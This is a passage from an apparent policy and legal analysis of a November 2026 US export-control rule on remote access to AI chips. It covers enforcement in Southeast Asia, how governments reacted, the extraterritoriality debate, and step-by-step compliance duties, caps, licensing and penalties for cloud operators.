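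The public evidence is much better for Southeast Asia than for Brazil. Singapore has charged people with fraud over servers, and Malaysia is checking whether chips left the country improperly. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in Indonesia found server racks without their GPUs. This suggests the chips were never installed there, but it doesn't show where they went. For Thailand, the evidence is Kratsios's accusation about Moonshot, which concerned renting rather than smuggling.

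There is no comparable case for Brazil. TikTok announced a large data center in the state of Ceará in 2025, which may have drawn officials' attention. But a Chinese company's plan to use computing power in Brazil is not evidence that anyone is sending chips from Brazil to China.

The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list without another rule, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS may need this power because an operator could avoid the destination requirement by building in the Philippines instead. Section 744.24 would still apply there, but the supplier would not need a license to equip a data center for local customers.

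The exclusion for American companies is narrower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which also favored companies from 18 partner countries. A Japanese cloud company can generally receive H100s in Tokyo without a license but now needs one for its data center in Johor. An American competitor in Johor is exempt, but only if monthly reports are filed, as Stan notes.

Treating American companies differently is reasonable on security grounds, since US authorities can demand their records and prosecute their managers. But the risk of diversion depends on how well a company guards its chips, and BIS has not explained why a Japanese bank's data center in Singapore is riskier than an American startup's. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over everyone else in five growing markets.

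### Enforcement without police powers

BIS cannot search a building in Kuala Lumpur on its own authority. It sends export control officers to check how buyers use American items, but in practice they need the buyer and the local government to cooperate. ABC News reported that Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 alongside Singaporean law enforcement. Indonesian officials carried out the raid in Indonesia as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested.

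BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2025. The officer in Singapore covered much of Southeast Asia and many products besides AI chips. BIS may have added officers since, but Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A visiting officer can count servers, but BIS needs the operator's contracts and usage records to determine who is logging in.

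BIS can use its more powerful tools without entering the data center. It can put an operator on the Entity List, which cuts off new supplies. It can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR. A temporary denial order can last 180 days, and BIS can renew it. Such an order can affect an operator's existing chips more than an Entity List designation does, because it also restricts others from servicing American equipment the operator already has.

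In 2018 a denial order forced ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, to stop its main operations within weeks. ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted. BIS has also enforced a foreign direct product rule. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over drives it had made abroad and sold to Huawei. But ZTE depended on American parts, and Seagate runs much of its business from California, so both had more to lose than a small operator in Johor that has all the chips it needs and no assets in the United States.

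BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions would hurt exporters with no connection to data centers, which gives a government more reason to police its data center operators. BIS does not say what would count as tolerating evasion, so a country that simply declines to enforce American law, as Singapore has always done, cannot tell whether it is at risk.

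### How other governments responded

Malaysia has the most to lose of the four Southeast Asian countries, and its position has shifted. On November 18 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with the US rules on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington about the licensing requirements and about services to third parties.

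By December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS takes almost the reverse approach. It exempts American companies from the destination requirement and applies it to everyone else. Anwar cannot exempt the others, because their suppliers need the license from BIS. Malaysia could only decline to help BIS find violations.

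*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data center and cloud investment in Malaysia at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled. That was on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, so the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders.

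The other Southeast Asian governments were more accommodating. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US authorities. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Ang reported all three responses. Brazil and the EU do not appear to have taken a public position by early December.

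China objected most strongly. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that it interfered with normal trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Under rules China adopted in 2021, its Commerce Ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that restrict Chinese companies' dealings with third countries, and a company harmed by someone's compliance can sue in a Chinese court. An operator with business in China might then have to violate either the US rule or the Chinese order.

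### Is this overreach?

States normally regulate what happens on their territory and what their own citizens and companies do. Neither principle gives the United States an obvious claim to regulate a Malaysian company that rents a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese company. In June 1982, the Reagan administration extended export controls to European companies that were using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments objected on similar grounds, calling the controls contrary to international law, and some ordered their companies to honor the contracts. The United States withdrew the controls that November.

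The United States responds that it is setting terms for the use of its own technology, which nobody has to buy. BIS adds that the rule only keeps companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. China is also poorly placed to object in principle, because in October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths or are made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended those controls the next month.

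According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, the US government was assuming that industry and partners would eventually stop resisting the October 2023 controls and align with it. So far that assumption has held fairly well in Southeast Asia, where governments have complained about the cost but mostly promised to cooperate. Their promises are evidence of American leverage, not of agreement that the rule is lawful. A Malaysian operator has few alternatives to Nvidia, whereas European governments had alternatives to American pipeline technology in 1982.

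The argument about terms of use is much stronger for new chips than for old ones, because an operator that orders H100s today knows the conditions and can refuse them. An operator that bought its chips in 2025 never agreed to ask BIS before renting them to a customer from Beijing.

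## What cloud operators must now do

Cloud operators must now know who their customers are, whether or not they ever agreed to the terms set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's November 2026 rule requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any owners in Country Group D:5 or Macau. In 2009, BIS told a cloud provider that it did not have to ask customers their nationality. Operators still don't have to ask about individual users, but they must find out where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

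BIS presents these checks as part of complying with the license requirement. An operator that skips them and has no Chinese customers probably hasn't violated anything. If it skips them and 2,000 of its chips are serving a company in Beijing, it will have trouble persuading BIS that it did not know. (The same goes for companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries, but the best-known customers are Chinese.)

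### Find the parent company

An operator can start with the company that signed the contract and look up its shareholders in the company registry. If a shareholder is another company, the operator looks up that company's shareholders, and repeats this until it reaches individuals, a government, or a company that nobody else controls. It also has to find each company's head office, which may not be where the company is registered. Many large Chinese technology companies have a parent company that is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen.

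The Megaspeed case showed that registries are not enough on their own. An operator should compare the paperwork with what it can observe, such as who pays the bills and where the customer's administrators log in. If a company in Hangzhou pays for a Singapore startup's 800 chips, the startup should be able to explain why. Even if the Hangzhou company is only a client, the startup may be training a model for it, which also counts.

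BIS wants these checks partly to stop companies from escaping the rule through reorganizations and spin-offs, according to the Japanese news report *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A customer that moves its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore in December 2026 warrants more questions than one that has always been there.

### Ask about the customer's customers

The rule covers computing supplied "for" a Chinese company as well as computing supplied to one. 日本時事新聞 explains that BIS treats computing supplied to a non-Chinese customer as "for" a Chinese company if the operator knows that the customer is training an AI model for that company, taking part in the training, or providing the company with a model. The operator therefore has to ask its larger customers whether they resell computing and whether they build or supply models for anyone else.

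"Providing a model" could be read broadly enough to include selling access to a chatbot. Suppose an American AI developer rents 5,000 chips in Japan and sells access to its chatbot to thousands of businesses, one of them in Beijing. On that reading, some of the developer's computing is for a Chinese company, but there is no obvious way to work out how much. Counting all 5,000 chips because of one subscriber would vastly overstate that company's use. An operator with a tenant like this should ask BIS how to count the chips, or have the developer report how much of its traffic comes from Chinese companies.

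Resellers may refuse to name their customers, because the operator could then approach those customers directly. As a compromise, the reseller could give its customer list to an outside auditor. The auditor would tell the operator only how many chips serve Chinese companies and whether any of those companies share a parent with the operator's own customers.

### Count what customers can use at once

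The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, which 758 H100s exceed. Because BIS writes of "access" to computing power, it is safer to measure the most a customer can use at one time than its average use. By that measure, a Chinese customer that averages 500 H100s but can use 900 at the end of the month is over the threshold.

An operator can handle fluctuating use by setting a cap in the software that assigns jobs to chips. When a customer reaches the cap, its next job waits. The operator could cap each Chinese customer separately or let them all share a pool of 757 H100s, which would leave fewer chips idle. The total has to include chips in any linked data centers.

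The cap should be set in TPP rather than the number of chips. If an operator replaces a customer's 600 H100s with 600 GPUs of the kind used in GB300 racks, the customer's computing power rises from 9.5 million to 36 million TPP, although the customer is still paying for 600 chips.

The operator also has to check whether one Chinese company dominates the data center. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS says that its older controls already apply if a Chinese company is the main remote user and takes more than 50 percent of the computing power. BIS generally presumes that it will deny licenses under those controls, so the operator cannot count on the case-by-case review available under § 744.24. The Malaysian rental is an example because the Beijing company uses all 1,000 chips. The operator could dispute BIS's reading of the older rules, but it should see a lawyer before describing the arrangement in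 a license application.

### Cap, separate, license or stop

An operator below the threshold can keep its Chinese customers as long as they stay under the cap. An operator above the threshold can shrink or end some contracts, or apply for a license.

Moving the Chinese customers to a separate site, as Morrison Foerster suggests, may protect the operator's other business, but the operator still needs a license if those customers exceed the limit there. The new site must not share workloads with the old one, or BIS may treat the two as linked. It is riskier to split a single customer's 1,400 H100s between two unlinked sites so that neither exceeds the limit, because the EAR separately forbid transactions meant to evade the regulations.

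A customer may instead qualify for the exemption for recommender systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that the exemption comes with a reporting requirement and covers only AI designed and used solely to rank, filter or recommend products and content. It excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, even if they also make recommendations. An online store's system that picks shoes for each shopper could qualify, but probably not if it also writes the product descriptions. Before relying on the exemption, the operator needs a written statement from the customer about what it will run, and some way to check that statement.

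### An operator in Johor

Suppose an operator in Johor has 4,000 H100s, all of which arrived before November 2026. A Chinese online retailer rents 600 of them to train a language model. A reseller in Singapore rents another 1,000 and has not said who its customers are. The operator has checked its other customers and found no Chinese connection.

The retailer's chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is under the threshold, and make up 15 percent of the data center, which is well under half. But if BIS counts all Chinese customers together, the operator has room for only 157 more H100s.

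| What the operator learns about the reseller's 1,000 chips | H100s serving Chinese companies | Does the operator need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese company uses them | 600 | No |
| A company in Shanghai uses 150 | 750 | No, but it has room for only seven more |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies use 400 between them | 1,000 | Yes if BIS counts all Chinese customers together, no if it counts each separately |
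| Another subsidiary of the retailer's parent uses 400 | 1,000 | Yes, unless BIS ignores the common parent |
| The reseller refuses to answer | 600 to 1,600 | The operator cannot tell, and should not assume that the answer is no |

The operator could solve the problem by cutting the reseller from 1,000 chips to 157, whoever the reseller's customers are. Dropping the retailer would not be enough, because the reseller's 1,000 chips could exceed the limit by themselves. The 843 chips the operator would take back earn it about $14.8 million a year at $2 per chip-hour.

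So the operator should first offer the reseller a new contract. The reseller could keep all 1,000 chips if it identified its customers and their parents and let Chinese companies use no more than 157. If the reseller refused, the operator would have good reason to suspect that Chinese companies were using more than that, and should reduce the reseller's chips or apply for a license. If Chinese companies had already been using more than 757 chips before BIS published the rule, the operator would have to get a license within the 90-day period or reduce their use.

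The operator will soon have to answer BIS's questions if it wants to grow, because its supplier needs a license to send any more of these chips to Malaysia.

### Applying for a license

A foreign operator can apply to BIS for an in-country transfer itself, for free, through the agency's online system. For a new shipment from the United States, the American exporter applies. Both applications identify the chips, their quantity and value, the parties involved, and the end use.

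Since BIS presumes neither approval nor denial, the applicant has to persuade it that the risk is manageable. The H200 policy suggests that BIS wants to know, among other things, who the remote users are and how the buyer screens them. An operator could also offer to cap the customer's computing power, keep usage logs and admit inspectors. It should ask for enough capacity to cover the customer's likely growth, because a license authorizes only what BIS has approved.

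### Contracts, records and changes of use

Even after an operator has checked a customer thoroughly, a change in the customer's ownership can put the operator over the limit. Suppose a company in Hangzhou buys a Singapore startup that is renting 800 H100s. From that day, the operator is supplying more than 12 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent, even though the chips and the work are the same. The operator cannot get a license in a day, so its contract should require advance notice of a change in ownership and allow it to reduce the number of chips the startup rents.

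A contract that protects the operator would have the customer:

- state where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and give notice before either changes
- accept a cap on its computing power
- disclose any resale, and any work on models for Chinese companies
- put the same terms in its own contracts if it is a reseller
- let the operator suspend service if continuing would require a license
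- consent to the operator giving its details to BIS

The operator should repeat its ownership checks regularly, and whenever a customer changes its name, payment details or order size. It should also recalculate the total computing power whenever it installs faster chips or links another site.

The EAR generally require companies to keep records of a transaction for five years. This duty applies to people under US jurisdiction, so a Malaysian operator with no American presence might dispute that it is bound by it. Discarding the records would still be unwise, because if BIS accuses the operator of having served a Chinese company above the limit, its best defense will be a daily record of how many chips each customer could use and the documents it relied on to identify the owners. The operator can keep both without storing a copy of what customers ran.

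### What the chip seller has to do

The seller and the operator investigate many of the same people. The seller is responsible for what it knows when it ships or transfers the chips, but the operator has to keep watching those people afterward.

| Task | Chip seller | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who owns the operator | Yes | Provides the information |
| Find out whom the data center will serve | Before each shipment | Before each contract and throughout it |
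| Get a license for new chips | Yes, if one is necessary | Provides information about its customers |
| Get a license when Chinese customers later push the data center over the limit | No | Yes |
| Get a license to sell used chips to another local company | No | Yes, if the rules on destination, buyer or use require one |

The seller has to check the operator's parent company even if the data center has no Chinese customers, because the headquarters test still applies to the operator.

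Sellers cannot meet their own obligations without the operator's help, because only the operator knows who its customers are. A seller will probably ask for a signed statement about them and for permission to check it. The operator should be careful about what it signs, because if it promises to have no Chinese customers at all, it gives up business that the rule allows. If that promise is false, the operator may also have made a false statement in connection with an export, which is a separate violation of the EAR.

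### Monthly reports on American data centers

The exclusion for American companies in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries depends on monthly reports, which the company that sends the chips must file. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as subject to reporting by "the exporter, reexporter, or transferor". An American cloud company that ships its own servers from California to Singapore is the exporter and files the report itself. If it buys servers that a Taiwanese manufacturer ships to Singapore, the manufacturer files, and if its Singapore subsidiary buys from a local distributor, the distributor files. When another company files, the American company should get written confirmation that it has done so, since a missing report could leave the delivery without a valid exclusion.

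Under the new § 743.10, the report gives the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all parties to the transaction and of their ultimate parents, 日本時事新聞 says. It also gives the final destination and each product's name, classification number and TPP. These details help BIS track where the chips are, but they do not identify the cloud customers who will use them. Filers should check the current instructions each month because BIS warns on its website that they "may change".

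### When the operator cannot see the work

Many cloud operators promise not to look at what their customers run, and some cannot look. This matters less under the November 2026 rule than under the controls on weapons and military-intelligence work, because an operator can usually tell how many chips each account can use without reading customer data, and it can investigate ownership from documents.

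The operator needs to know more about the work if a customer claims the recommender exemption, or if a customer from elsewhere might be training models for a Chinese company. The EAR define knowledge so broadly that the operator cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. It may also find clues without reading anyone's data. A recommender system serving live shoppers is usually busiest when people are awake, while a large training run can keep hundreds of chips near full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. But recommender systems also need training, so a steady load is a reason to ask questions, not proof that the customer lied.

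It is harder to say how much checking is enough. For a customer renting ten chips, a signed statement and a registry search would seem reasonable. For one renting 700, an operator could be expected to obtain an ownership chart and check it against other evidence. BIS would judge operators by what they knew or avoided learning, and it can be hard to tell an honest customer with complicated ownership from a dishonest one.

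Privacy law limits some of these checks. Data protection laws in Malaysia and the EU cover information about individuals, so they generally do not prevent an operator from recording that a company has a parent in Beijing, but they do apply to the names and passport numbers of the company's individual owners. An operator in Frankfurt cannot justify collecting those details on the grounds that American law requires it, because the EU accepts a legal obligation as a basis for using personal data only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state. The operator would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in avoiding penalties, and could collect only what it needs.

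Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle. China's Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without Beijing's approval. A Chinese parent could cite that law to refuse to supply documents that the operator might pass to BIS. Even if the refusal were sincere, the operator would still lack the information, so its safest course would be to treat the customer as Chinese, which it almost certainly is.

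### The Affiliates Rule is still on hold

Operators may soon also have to check ownership because of what exporters call the Affiliates Rule. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 to extend the restrictions on certain listed companies to businesses they own. BIS suspended it until November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a page that also summarizes newer federal notices.

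The rule would cover any company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* says the rule replaced a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listed company's separate subsidiary did not automatically face the same restrictions. The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, on a list of military end users, and on part of the Treasury's sanctions list. BIS did not extend it to companies under denial orders, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025).

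Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, points out that stakes held by different listed companies are added together. If one company on the Entity List owned 30 percent of a data center operator and another owned 20 percent, the operator would face the Entity List's restrictions on receiving items, which for many companies cover even spare parts. Smaller stakes would not trigger the rule, but BIS said that a significant minority stake, or an executive with ties to a listed company, would be a red flag.

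The Affiliates Rule and § 744.24 use different tests. A company in Shanghai with no listed owners counts under § 744.24 but not under the Affiliates Rule. The Affiliates Rule would cover a French company half-owned by a listed Russian one, but the French company's status under § 744.24 depends on whether the Russian company is its ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule would restrict what the French company could receive, not what computing it could rent. Operators should check their own shareholders before January 10, because the Affiliates Rule could cut off their supplies even if none of their customers is Chinese.

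### Penalties

Under ECRA, a willful violation of the EAR carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require willfulness. In January 2025 the Commerce Department set the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

For AI chips, the maximum civil penalty usually depends on the value of the transaction. If a seller ships 50 H100s at $30,000 each without a necessary license, the maximum is $3 million, twice the value of the sale. The transaction's value is less clear when a cloud operator takes on a Chinese customer. Renting out 1,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour brings in $17.5 million, which would make the maximum $35 million. If BIS used the value of the chips instead, the maximum would be $60 million.

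BIS often settles for much less. According to Crowell & Moring, it fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million in January 2026 after Exyte's Shanghai affiliate admitted to illegally causing the transfer of about $2.8 million worth of items. The case shows that foreign companies do pay such penalties, though Exyte does business in the United States and so had more reason to settle than an operator that works only in Johor. An operator can usually expect a smaller penalty if it reports its own violation before BIS finds out.

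### What compliance costs

BIS expects the November 2026 rule to add a net total of about 970 reports a year, according to 日本時事新聞. It estimates that they will take 440 hours and cost $16,720, or about 27 minutes and $17 per report.

These figures may be realistic for filling out a form, but they leave out the cost of tracing owners, changing contracts and software, hiring lawyers, and perhaps turning customers away. If the operator in Johor took back 843 chips and could not rent them to anyone else, it would lose nearly 900 times BIS's estimate for the whole industry. BIS's estimates for other rules are similarly narrow. When it removed three chip plants in China from its list of validated end users in 2025, it expected about 1,000 more license applications a year and 495 hours of work, or half an hour per application, according to PRIA.

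Large cloud companies already screen customers for sanctions and can add questions about where a customer is headquartered. A small operator may have to build a whole screening system for a few contracts, and might find it cheaper to refuse every customer with a Chinese connection, including those the rule allows it to serve.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

If Congress passes either version of the Remote Access Security Act and BIS uses the new power, an operator could need a license simply to give a customer access. The change would be greatest for American data centers, because § 744.24 does not cover them and they could have to do the same work as the operator in Johor. The Commerce Department considered how this might work in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large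 AI models.

Both bills take account of where the user is, so BIS could require operators to record where customers log in as well as who owns them. Under the House bill's negligence standard, an operator would also want evidence that its checks were reasonable, not just that it didn't know of a violation.

Licensing access would be simpler in one respect than the November 2026 rule. BIS could approve a named customer for a stated amount of computing, and the operator would not have to work out whether accepting another order amounted to transferring its chips. A Japanese bank's chips would not need a license just because a Chinese company was renting others in the same building.
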